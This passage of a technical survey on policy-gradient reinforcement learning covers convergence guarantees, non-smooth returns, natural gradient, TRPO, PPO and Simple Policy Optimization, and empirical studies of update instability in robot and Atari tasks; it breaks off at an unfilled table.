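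$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal A|}{\alpha K}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2K},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The number of states does not appear. For $\gamma=0.99$ and a large step size, 10,000 updates bring the return within about 1 of the optimum, on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Convergence that takes exponential time

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how small $c$ can become. They construct a problem with three actions per state in which ordinary softmax policy gradient needs at least

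$$\frac1\alpha\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,\Omega(1/(1-\gamma))}}$$

updates, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $\Omega(\cdot)$ means "at least a constant times". The horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent. The gradients are exact, the initial policy is favourable and the starting states cover the problem well, so neither noise nor poor exploration explains the delay.

In this problem, the best action in one state does better than the others only once the policy has learned to act well in later states. Until then, the gradient lowers that action's probability. The longer this lasts, the smaller the probability becomes and the longer the recovery takes, as in the two-reward example. Each delay therefore lengthens the next. If each delay were the previous one raised to the power 1.5, a first delay of 100 updates would lead to delays of 1,000, then about 32,000, then about 5.6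 million.

With a small enough step size, each of these updates raises the return, as in Kakade and Langford's plateau example. A guarantee that the return never falls protects a real machine during training, but even a program that never changes its policy meets it. Convergence in the limit does not give this protection, because it allows any number of bad policies along the way. For example, gradient ascent with noisy estimates and gradually shrinking steps can lower the return thousands of times and still converge.

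Ahmed and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. About 25% of runs from random initial policies ended at the lesser reward. The convergence theorem does not cover this case because it requires that episodes can start in any state, and every episode here began in the same corner. The policies from the failed runs lay in a very flat region of the objective, separated from the better solution by a valley of poor policies. When a bonus for randomness was added to the reward and gradually withdrawn, no runs ended at the lesser reward.

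### Constant step sizes with sampled gradients

With sampled gradients of variance $v$ per episode and a constant step size of at most $1/\beta$, the smoothness inequality limits the average squared gradient over $K$ updates to

$$\frac{2\,(J_{\max}-J_0)}{\alpha K}+\frac{\alpha\beta v}{N}.$$

The second term does not shrink with more updates. Removing it generally requires a smaller step size or a larger batch.

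Softmax policies can avoid this limit because their gradient noise shrinks as they become more deterministic. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024) proved in *Small Steps No More* that, for problems with a single decision, sampled gradient ascent converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant step size, even one far too large for the smoothness inequality.

A choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5 shows part of the reason. Suppose the program keeps choosing the worse action. Each choice lowers the better action's probability, but by less and less, and after $k$ choices that probability is roughly $1/(\alpha k)$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the program is certain to try the better action again.

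Natural gradient steps converge faster than plain ones with exact gradients, but they lack this protection when gradients are estimated from samples. If the program estimates the value of the chosen action by dividing its reward by its probability, every choice of the worse action cuts the odds of the better one by at least a fixed factor. As long as a run keeps choosing the worse action, its probabilities of choosing the better one therefore have a finite sum, so it may never choose the better one. With a step size of 1 and even odds at the start, about 24% of runs never do.

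Gradient ascent can eventually settle on the best action and still lose a lot of reward on the way. For two actions, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Stochastic Gradient Really Succeed for Bandits?* that this loss depends on whether the constant step size is below a threshold proportional to the difference between the two average rewards. Below the threshold, the total reward lost through wrong choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, while above it the loss can grow as a power of that number. Choosing a good constant step therefore requires knowing roughly how much better the best action is before the program has learned it.

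### When the return is not smooth

All of this assumes a finite $\beta$. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies control problems with continuous states in which the return may have no usable gradient.

In a chaotic or unstable system, a small disturbance grows as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. Discounting shrinks its effect on the return by $\gamma^t$. If $\lambda<-\ln\gamma$, discounting wins, and a small disturbance has a proportionally small effect. If $\lambda$ is larger, a disturbance of size $\eta$ grows to the size of the whole state space after about $\ln(1/\eta)/\lambda$ steps. From then on the two trajectories have nothing to do with each other, and the discounted difference between their costs is of the order of

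$$\gamma^{\ln(1/\eta)/\lambda}=\eta^{\,-\ln\gamma/\lambda}.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the return of a deterministic policy is Hölder continuous in the policy's parameters, with at least this exponent. An exponent below 1 allows the return to change infinitely steeply.

If disturbances double every ten steps, then $\lambda=0.069$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the threshold $-\ln\gamma$ is 0.105, which is above $\lambda$, so the return changes in proportion to the parameter change. At $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is 0.010, which is below $\lambda$, and the exponent is 0.145. A parameter change of one millionth can then change the return by on the order of 0.1.

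Although Wang and colleagues title this theorem "non-smoothness", it limits how rough the return can be and does not prove that it is rough. With a constant cost, for example, the return is perfectly flat whatever the dynamics. The evidence for roughness comes from examples. In one, the state follows the logistic map, $s_{t+1}=\theta s_t(1-s_t)$, with the policy parameter $\theta$ between 3.3 and 3.9. Plots of the return become more jagged as $\gamma$ rises, and at high discount factors the return fluctuates violently even within a tiny interval. (Wang and colleagues date the onset of chaos to 3.3, but for this map it begins near 3.57.)

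They also propose a test for neural network policies, which adds random noise of several sizes to the parameters and plots the log variance of the return against the log noise size. A smooth return gives a slope of about 2, and a lower slope indicates roughness. At $\gamma=0.9$ the slope for an inverted pendulum was 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum, the estimated exponent was 0.43, and for Hopper the slope was far below 2. Hopper's return looked almost straight along the gradient direction at $\gamma=0.8$ and extremely jagged at 0.99.

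These measurements use sums over 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues note that the return over a finite horizon is smooth if the dynamics are differentiable, so a gradient may exist. But if disturbances double every ten steps, they can grow by a factor of $2^{100}$ over 1,000 steps, and a smoothness constant that large limits the step size to values too small to be useful.

This is consistent with the finite $\beta$ that Papini and colleagues derive for every environment with bounded rewards, including chaotic ones, because their policies choose actions at random. Random actions average the return over many trajectories, which makes it a smoother function of the parameters. The smoothness constant grows as $1/\sigma^2$ as the randomness decreases. For the Gaussian policy above, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.01$, it is $2\times10^8$, and the guaranteed step size is $5\times10^{-9}$. Wang and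 colleagues estimated their gradients with a random policy but plotted the return with the randomness switched off, so their curves show a rougher function than the one REINFORCE maximizes. The rougher function still matters when a policy is trained with random actions and deployed without them, because a tiny change in the parameters may alter the deployed policy's performance.

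## Limiting policy change: natural gradient, TRPO and PPO

The harm an update can do depends on how much it changes the action probabilities, but a step size limits the change in the parameters. Natural gradient, TRPO and PPO all try to control the change in probabilities.

### The same step, different changes in behaviour

Suppose a policy has two actions and one parameter $\theta$, the logit, and chooses the first action with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The table shows the effect of adding 1 to $\theta$.

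| $p$ before | $p$ after | TV | KL($\pi$‖$\pi'$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.120 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The step at even odds changes the policy 33 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as the step at 0.99. A limit on parameter change that is safe at even odds is therefore needlessly strict for a nearly deterministic policy.

The units of a parameter are also arbitrary. If the logit is written as $10\theta$ instead of $\theta$, the slope of the return with respect to $\theta$ becomes ten times as large, and each unit of $\theta$ moves the logit ten times as far. A gradient step with the same learning rate then moves the logit 100 times as far, although the task and the set of possible policies are the same.

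### The natural gradient

The natural gradient gives the direction of the parameter change that raises the return most among all changes that alter the policy by the same small KL divergence.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the surrogate objective, $\Delta$ the parameter change and $\delta$ the limit on the KL divergence, averaged over the states the old policy visits. For a small change, the surrogate rises by $g\cdot\Delta$. The KL divergence is zero at $\Delta=0$ and never negative, so it has a minimum there and its first derivatives vanish. What remains is quadratic:

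$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta,\qquad F=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a|s)^{\top}.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each combination of parameters affects the action probabilities. At the best $\Delta$, the gradient of the gain must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so $g=\lambda F\Delta$ for some number $\lambda$. The direction is therefore $F^{-1}g$, the natural gradient, and the KL limit fixes the length:

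$$\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

Replacing the KL limit with a limit on $\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2$ gives the ordinary gradient direction, as Schulman and colleagues show in the TRPO paper.

For the two-action policy, $F=p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$. A KL limit of 0.01 allows $\theta$ to change by up to 0.28 at $p=0.5$ and up to 1.42 at $p=0.99$. Writing the logit as $10\theta$ instead of $\theta$ makes $F$ 100 times as large and the step in $\theta$ one tenth as long, so the updated policy is the same.

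*A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) showed that the natural gradient moves the policy towards the action with the highest estimated value, not just towards better actions. A single decision among three actions, each with its own softmax score, illustrates the difference.

| Reward | Probability | Advantage | Change in score, ordinary gradient | Change in score, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
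| 2 | 0.01 | +1.49 | +0.015 | +1.49 |
| 1 | 0.49 | +0.49 | +0.240 | +0.49 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.255 | −0.51 |

The ordinary gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, so it raises the second-best action's score sixteen times as fast as the best action's. The natural gradient raises the best action's score most.

The classic natural gradient method updates the parameters by a fixed multiple of $F^{-1}g$. The KL divergence of a step therefore grows with the square of the gradient's length, so one batch with an unusually large gradient estimate can change the policy far too much. TRPO instead scales each step to a fixed KL divergence.

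### One TRPO update

Trust Region Policy Optimization maximises the surrogate objective subject to a limit $\delta$ on the average KL divergence. One update has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Estimate the value of each action taken from the discounted rewards that followed it. Subtracting a baseline gives advantages.
3. Compute the surrogate's gradient $g$ and solve $Fx=g$ for the direction $x$.
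4. Multiply $x$ by $\sqrt{2\delta/(x^{\top}Fx)}$, the length at which the quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of $\delta$.
5. Shorten the step repeatedly until the estimated surrogate is higher than before and the measured KL divergence is within the limit.

Schulman and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ throughout. In their main runs, each update used 50,000 simulated time steps for a swimming robot and a million for the Hopper and Walker.

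The third step can be done without storing $F$, which would have had more than 1.1 billion entries for the 33,500-parameter policy used for Atari games. The conjugate gradient algorithm solves the equation using only products of $F$ with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Each iteration uses one product to reduce the remaining error along a new direction without undoing earlier progress. Ten iterations were enough, and using a tenth of the data for the products reduced their total computation to about that of one gradient.

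The last step, the line search, is necessary because the quadratic formula only approximates the KL divergence. If the two-action policy at $p=0.99$ lowers its logit by the permitted 1.42, the true KL divergence is 0.017, not the estimated 0.01. Schulman and colleagues found that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

For example, in the front-and-back task, the program cannot distinguish two states and the return is $p(1-p)$. From $p=0.1$, the full step leads to $p=0.151$ with a KL divergence of 0.0113, slightly over the limit. Halving the change in the logit gives $p=0.123$ and a KL divergence of 0.003. The line search accepts this step, which raises the return from 0.090 to 0.108.

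A variant called vine requires a simulator that can return to any earlier state. It goes back to a sample of visited states and tries several actions in each, using the same random numbers so that chance affects all the actions alike. This gives much better advantage estimates per sample but needs many more simulator runs. Vine does not work on a physical robot, which cannot be reset to an arbitrary state.

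### Where TRPO departs from its theorem

The theorem behind TRPO guarantees improvement for an update that maximises the surrogate minus a penalty on the *maximum* KL divergence over all states, computed with exact advantages. As Schulman and colleagues acknowledge, the algorithm does not use the penalty, the maximum KL divergence or exact advantages.

TRPO replaces the theorem's large penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, because a smaller penalty is hard to choose well. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.07, but at $\gamma=0.99$ the theorem guarantees nothing once that distance exceeds 0.005.

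A fixed limit also keeps the steps equally long however small the gradient becomes. On the front-and-back task, a TRPO step from $p=0.49$ overshoots the optimum at 0.5 and lands at $p=0.56$, yet it passes the line search. The return falls from 0.2499 to 0.2463 even though every advantage is exact, and later updates keep moving $p$ back and forth across the optimum. With a penalty, the step would have shrunk with the gradient. Lowering $\delta$ during training reduces the overshoot.

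Limiting the average KL divergence instead of the maximum leaves rarely visited states almost unprotected. A state that accounts for 1% of visits can have a KL divergence of 1 without breaking an average limit of 0.01, if the policy stays the same elsewhere. That is enough to raise an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.965. Schulman and colleagues could test the maximum limit only on balancing a pole on a cart, with a linear policy of six parameters. The maximum version learned somewhat more slowly than the average version, and they concluded that the two limits have similar effects. This is weak evidence that the same holds for a large network controlling a machine with rare but dangerous states.

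TRPO's remaining departure from the theory is its use of estimated advantages. Schulman and colleagues state that Kakade and Langford's treatment of estimation error would carry over, but they omit it. The line search does not protect against this error, because it evaluates the surrogate on the same samples that determined the update direction. If an unlucky batch makes a bad action look good, the estimated surrogate rises as the policy makes that action more likely.

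In experiments, TRPO still worked much better than a natural gradient with a fixed multiplier. In results averaged over five runs per task, both methods learned to balance the pole and to swim, but only TRPO learned to make the Hopper and Walker move forward. This was despite Schulman and colleagues trying a range of multipliers for the natural gradient and keeping the best. They claim only that TRPO tends to improve monotonically.

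### One PPO update

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is also meant to limit how much each update changes the policy, but it uses ordinary gradient steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed it because TRPO is complicated and does not suit networks that contain random noise or share weights between the policy and the critic.

Let $\rho=\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$ be the probability ratio of a sampled action, $\hat A$ its estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ the clipping range, typically 0.2. PPO maximises the average over the samples of

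$$\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. For $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective has these values:

| Advantage | Ratio $\rho$ | $\rho\hat A$ | Clipped term | Objective | Slope in $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +1 |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | +1 |
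| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1 |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1 |

Once a good action's probability has risen by more than 20%, or a bad action's has fallen by more than 20%, its sample no longer contributes to the gradient. If the probability has moved the wrong way, so that a good action has become less likely or a bad one more likely, the sample keeps its full gradient and pushes the policy back. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms to preserve this correction. With the clipped term alone, a good action whose ratio had fallen to 0.7 would have no gradient to restore it.

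An update begins by running the policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once. The program then computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation and makes several passes (epochs) through the data in small random batches, taking a gradient step on each batch. With 2,048 time steps of data, batches of 64 and ten epochs, this gives 320 gradient steps. The critic trains on the same data.

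The PPO paper compared ways of limiting policy change on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. A KL penalty whose coefficient was doubled or halved to keep the divergence near a target averaged 0.74 at best, and the best fixed penalty averaged 0.72. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mainly because of very low scores on the HalfCheetah task.

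### Why the policy can leave the clipping range

At the start of each update, the new policy equals the old one, so every probability ratio is 1. The clipped objective has the same gradient as the unclipped surrogate at this point, so clipping does not affect the first gradient step. The size of that step depends only on the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the surrogate's gradient.

In the front-and-back task, a gradient step of size 1 on $p$ moves it from 0.1 to 0.9. PPO's first step does the same, raising the ratio for action 1 to 9. Clipping changes the later steps on the same data. In the front state, both actions' ratios have moved beyond the clipping range in the direction their advantages favour, so they no longer contribute to the gradient. In the back state, both ratios have moved in the wrong direction, so they still contribute. With exact averages over the old policy's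 data, $p$ falls by 0.1 per step at first and is 0.18 after ten steps in total, with a return of 0.148. On the unclipped surrogate, the second step would have taken $p$ to 1 and the return to zero.

Clipping protected the policy in that case because some samples still pushed it in the opposite direction. Without such samples, the policy can keep changing in a state where clipping has removed the incentive to change it. For example, suppose two equally common states, X and Y, share a parameter $\theta$. The logit of the better action is $10\theta$ in X and $\theta$ in Y, and its advantage is the same in both. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where each of the two actions has probability 0.5. Once the better action's probability in X reaches 0.6, all samples from X have zero gradient, so they can't counteract further changes to $\theta$. Samples from Y keep increasing $\theta$ until the probability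 in Y is also 0.6, by which point the probability in X is 0.98.

Optimisers with momentum, such as Adam, add to the effect because they keep updating the parameters in the direction of earlier gradients for a while after the current gradient has become zero.

The policy can also change a lot while the ratio stays within the range. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 proof by Wang, He and Tan that, with three or more actions, the KL divergence in a state can be arbitrarily large even if the sampled action's ratio is within the range. The policy can keep the sampled action's probability fixed and move nearly all of another action's probability to a third. This matters less in a large batch that samples all the actions, because the average of $|\rho-1|$ under the old policy is twice the total variation distance. It matters more for language models, whose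 vocabularies are so large that most actions never appear in the batch.

PPO's objective is a lower bound on the surrogate, not on the return. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that the usual version, without a KL term, therefore loses the improvement guarantee. On the front-and-back task, for example, the clipped objective starting from $p=0.49$ is highest at $p=0.588$. The ratio limits of Delgrange and colleagues allow the same harmful step.

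### What Engstrom and colleagues found

If clipping doesn't enforce a trust region, something else must explain part of PPO's success. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine changes in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out. They include dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, normalising observations, lowering the learning rate during training, and clipping the critic's updates. None is specific to PPO, so the researchers added such changes to TRPO and removed them from PPO. They trained at least 80 policies for each average return in the table.

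| Method | Code-level changes | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Adding the changes raised the return in all six comparisons, by 9% to 76%. Switching from TRPO to PPO affected it by between −22% and +15%. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the changes matter more than the choice of algorithm, and most of the table supports this. But with the changes, TRPO did better on Humanoid and PPO did better on Walker2d, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. Their further claim that the algorithm has no significant effect once the changes are the same is therefore too strong.

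In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, PPO without clipping did about as well as standard PPO on two tasks and 13% worse on Walker2d. They searched for new settings after removing clipping, and the policy learning rates they chose were five to eight times lower than those for standard PPO. The PPO paper reported a seemingly contradictory score of −0.39 without clipping, but it kept the learning rate fixed. A well-chosen learning rate can apparently provide much of the benefit of clipping, while clipping makes a higher learning rate usable.

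They also measured how far apart successive policies were on Humanoid. The average KL divergence stayed within about 0.07, the limit they had set for TRPO, both for TRPO and for PPO with and without the changes. But the largest ratios regularly exceeded PPO's limit of $1+\epsilon$. PPO's KL divergence peaked halfway through training and then fell when the changes were included, but kept rising without them. The pattern was much the same on states from separate test runs.

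These experiments used small networks with tuned settings, and later results are less reassuring. Xie and colleagues cite the 2020 paper's finding of ratios as high as 40 and later studies that confirm PPO's dependence on code-level details. In their tests with three-layer policy networks, the batch average of $|\rho-1|$ never exceeded 0.23 on four of six robot tasks but passed 2,500 on the other two. It is therefore safer to measure the KL divergence and the ratios during each update than to assume that $\epsilon$ limits them. A common safeguard is to stop making passes over the data once the policy has moved too far.

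### PPO as approximate gradient ascent

PPO nevertheless remains among the most popular on-policy algorithms, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). It has been used to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. It is easy to add to existing policy-gradient code, and it takes many gradient steps on each batch. When the data comes from a robot or a slow simulator, those extra steps add little to the total training time.

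In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) base a theory on this reuse of data, without using trust regions. They treat each update as one correct policy-gradient step followed by steps with an increasingly biased gradient. The bias arises because the later steps still use the old policy's state visits and advantages. They prove that the bias is at most a constant $B$ times the distance between the current parameters and those that produced the data.

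Suppose first that all gradients are exact. Each of $C$ data collections supports $K$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, where $\eta$ is below the inverse of the smoothness constant. If no surrogate gradient is longer than $G$, then after $e$ steps the parameters have moved by at most $e\eta G$, and the bias is at most $Be\eta G$. Averaging its square over the $K$ steps gives the second term of the bound:

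$$\min\|\nabla J\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2(J_{\max}-J_0)}{\eta CK}+\frac{\eta^2(K-1)(2K-1)B^2G^2}{6}.$$

The first term falls with every additional step, whether or not the step uses new data. For a step size of 0.01, 1,000 data collections and all other constants equal to 1, the bound is 0.2 with one step per collection. It falls to 0.023 with ten steps, then rises to 0.33 with a hundred because the added bias outweighs the reduction in the first term. Reuse helps most when the step size is smaller than it needs to be. If a single gradient step already reaches the optimum, extra biased steps can only worsen the result.

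The main theorem covers sampled gradients and several passes over randomly shuffled data, which Döring and colleagues believe no earlier proof had included. It assumes the following:

- The states and actions are finite in number, episodes have a fixed length $T$, and rewards are bounded.
- For all parameter values, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ has a length of at most some constant and changes at most in proportion to the parameters.
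- The critic's advantage estimates are bounded, and their bias never exceeds a fixed amount.
- The learning rate is below $1/(\beta m)$, where $\beta$ is the smoothness constant and $m$ the number of small batches per pass.
- A sample drops out whenever its ratio leaves the range, whatever the sign of its advantage.
- The gradient includes the discount factor $\gamma^t$, which most PPO code omits.

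Neural networks generally don't satisfy the second condition or the definition of smoothing policies. The fifth condition removes the gradient that would bring the policy back when a ratio has moved in the wrong direction. In the front-and-back example, all four ratios are outside the range after the jump to $p=0.9$, so $p$ would stay there for the rest of the update under this rule. The theorem assumes a low learning rate, which is meant to exclude such jumps.

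Under these conditions, at least one of the policies produced during training has a small expected squared gradient. The bound on its size includes two terms that more updates cannot remove. One comes from sampling noise and shrinks with more data per update. The other is $12T^2$ times the squared product of the critic's bias and the limit on $\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|$. For 1,000-step episodes, a bias of 0.01 and a limit of 1, this term is 1,200, so the theorem can guarantee only a gradient length of about 35. Döring and colleagues admit that all the constants are huge and offer the result as an explanation of PPO's structure, not as practical guidance. The result does not show that the return rises at every update or that the final policy is good.

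Their analysis did uncover a flaw in how PPO estimates advantages near the end of an episode. In generalised advantage estimation, the weight of an estimate shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ for each further step of rewards it uses. When the data run out, the usual code gives all the remaining weight to the longest estimate. With $\lambda=0.95$ and ten steps left, that estimate gets 63% of the weight. It would get about 8% if the code instead rescaled the weights to sum to one. Rescaling them, with the actual end of the episode as the cutoff, made PPO learn substantially faster in a simulated moon landing, averaged over 20 runs. The final moments matter most in that task, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

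### Simple Policy Optimization

Xie and colleagues propose to repair clipping by giving every sample a gradient that points towards the edge of the range. Their method, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), replaces PPO's objective with

$$\rho\hat A-\frac{|\hat A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

This is highest at $\rho=1+\epsilon$ for a positive advantage and at $\rho=1-\epsilon$ for a negative one. With an advantage of 1 and $\epsilon=0.2$, the slope is $+0.5$ at a ratio of 1.1, zero at 1.2 and $-0.5$ at 1.3, where PPO's slope is zero. The gradient from a sample whose ratio has passed the limit therefore pushes the ratio back toward it.

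In the example with states X and Y, the SPO objective is highest where the better action has a probability of 0.61 in X and 0.51 in Y, whereas PPO's objective led to 0.98 and 0.60. SPO keeps the policy in X close to its limit, but the policy in Y hardly improves because any larger change in the shared parameter would move the policy in X too far. SPO's first gradient step in an update is the same as PPO's, since both objectives have slope $\hat A$ at a ratio of 1. SPO can therefore correct an oversized first step only afterwards.

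Xie and colleagues compared PPO and SPO on six simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, changing only the objective. With three-layer policy networks, each method had the higher average return on three tasks, but with seven layers SPO's was higher on all six. The deeper networks lowered PPO's returns on every task, in one case from 5,323 to 1,003, and raised SPO's on five of the six. PPO's average ratio deviation reached between 113 and 4,019 with the deeper networks, while SPO's never exceeded 0.2.

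The experiment kept the same settings as the networks grew, so it shows that SPO tolerates deeper networks without retuning, but a lower learning rate might have prevented some of PPO's runs from failing. In tests on Atari games with an 18-layer image network, reducing PPO's clipping range to 0.1 did not bring its ratios under control.

TRPO's theoretical guarantees are vacuous at the settings Xie and colleagues use, although they say that SPO benefits from them. If the average of $|\rho-1|$ is 0.2 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound of Achiam and colleagues subtracts 1,980 times the largest expected advantage in any state, while the surrogate gain can be at most 100 times that quantity. A guarantee would require an average deviation below about 0.01, and SPO's largest deviations in the robot tasks were between 0.07 and 0.19. The case for SPO therefore rests on its experiments, which give little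 reason to replace PPO in a small network that already trains well. For a deep network whose ratios move far from 1, SPO is a one-line change worth testing.

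## How instability appears in control and game tasks, and how to detect it

The guarantees are vacuous at the settings practitioners use, and PPO's clipping does not keep a policy inside the clipping range, so researchers have to measure what updates do to a large network. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots and Atari games, and it points to five causes of instability: steps that are too long, noisy gradients, wrong value estimates, a network that has lost its ability to learn, and a policy that no longer collects the data it needs to recover. All five can produce the same fall in a learning curve, but they need different remedies.

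### How good the gradient estimates are

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, trained PPO and TRPO on the Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid robots and checked the gradient estimates during training. Each update used 2,048 time steps of data, a standard amount. To approximate the true gradient, they ran the same policy for up to ten million steps. They compared each estimate with this approximation using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

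The agreement was poor, especially on Humanoid, the hardest task, and late in training. The cosine similarity was sometimes zero or negative. One likely reason for the decline during training is that better policies produce fewer independent samples. A robot that falls after 20 steps completes about a hundred episodes in 2,048 steps, while one that walks for 1,000 steps completes two.

The smoothness inequality shows what this costs. For a step of length $x$ in a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is $c$, the guaranteed gain is

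$$c\,\|\nabla J\|\,x-\frac{\beta}{2}x^2,$$

which is at most $c^2\|\nabla J\|^2/(2\beta)$. With a cosine of 0.1, the best step is a tenth as long as with the exact gradient, and its guaranteed gain is a hundredth as large. A step of the length that suits the exact gradient has no guaranteed gain unless the cosine is above 0.5.

The policies nevertheless kept improving. An estimate with a cosine of 0.1 is mostly noise, but it is still far better than a random direction. The Humanoid policy has roughly 30,000 parameters, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.006.

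On held-out data, the critic also fitted its training targets well but missed the actual returns by about 50%. Each target is the critic's previous estimate plus an estimated advantage, so a low training error mainly shows that the critic's new estimates are close to its recent ones. Even so, policies trained with this critic as a baseline earned almost ten times as much reward as policies trained without a baseline.

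Ilyas and colleagues then plotted the surrogate objective and the return along the direction of an update. Early in training, the two rose together. Later, with the usual amount of data, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the return much better, so sampling noise explains much of its error. PPO's steps still lowered the return even with the extra data, so a larger batch alone would not have fixed them. The plots show individual updates and don't measure how often updates were harmful, and the return still rose over whole runs.

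### One policy, a thousand possible updates

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how much the result of an update depends on the batch used. They saved 600 policies from runs of PPO and two off-policy actor-critic methods, TD3 and SAC, with 20 runs per method and ten checkpoints per run. From each saved policy they made 1,000 single updates, each with a different batch, and measured the return of every resulting policy over 1,000 time steps. They used a deterministic simulator, the same starting state each time and no random actions, so any difference in return came from the update.

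Their main measure is the left-tail probability, the share of updates after which the return is less than half its most common value. It was roughly 10% for the most fragile policies. Policies with the same average return differed widely on this measure. For example, two SAC policies for Hopper had about the same return, but one hopped upright and was robust to updates, while the other had a curved, sometimes faster gait and often fell after an update.

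The failures were sudden. Rahn and colleagues paired successful and failing policies that came from the same TD3 checkpoint. Both collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. The Walker fell over, ending the episode. The HalfCheetah, whose episodes do not end early, got stuck in a position that earned almost no reward, though it sometimes recovered.

An average learning curve hides this instability. Suppose a policy normally earns 4,000 but earns 500 at one evaluation in ten. The average over 20 such runs is about 3,650, with a standard deviation of only about 235 across evaluations. The plot shows a nearly steady line at a score that no single run earns. *For SALE* (2023) compares average and individual learning curves for real TD3 runs of five million steps. Individual runs still often dropped sharply between nearby evaluations in the last million steps,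 long after the early instability of training.

The size of the spread also depends on the training settings. Rahn and colleagues ran PPO with a learning rate six to ten times as high as those Ilyas and colleagues chose, though with larger batches. In a smaller test on four Atari games, single PPO updates also changed the return a lot, but the distributions had different shapes and the left-tail probability described them less well.

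Ilyas and colleagues found that a plot of the return looks jagged when each point averages a few episodes and fairly smooth when each averages many. Rahn and colleagues had no randomness to average away, so the deterministic policy's return is itself jagged, as in the plots of Wang and colleagues. These results are compatible because random actions smooth the return.

Fragile policies often have less fragile ones nearby in parameter space. Rahn and colleagues found almost no region of low average return along a straight line between the parameters of two policies from the same run, even when more than 100,000 updates separated them. Lines between policies from different runs crossed wide regions of low return. A single run therefore seems to stay in one region of high return, with narrow drops inside it. Policies became less fragile after forty TD3 steps that skipped any update that worsened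 the lower tail of returns than after forty ordinary steps.

How much parameter noise a policy tolerates also depends on the training method. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) adds random noise to the parameters of policies that solve their task and measures how much they tolerate before failing. It compares PPO with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing randomly perturbed copies of it. On simple control and grid tasks, policies from evolution strategies tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much noise as PPO's, depending on how one defines failure.

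### Can the critic give a warning?

Making a thousand trial updates takes too much computation for routine use. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) looks for a signal in the critic that takes less. It suggests that PPO is unstable where the critic's estimates do not correlate with the returns after an update. Its remedy is to replace the critic with one that predicts a distribution of returns, and to subtract a penalty from the advantage when that distribution has heavy tails (high kurtosis). The table gives the correlation between critic and return for PPO, and the standard deviation of the return after one update, averaged over ten runs.

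| Task | Correlation | PPO | PPO with rejected updates | Distributional critic only | With kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
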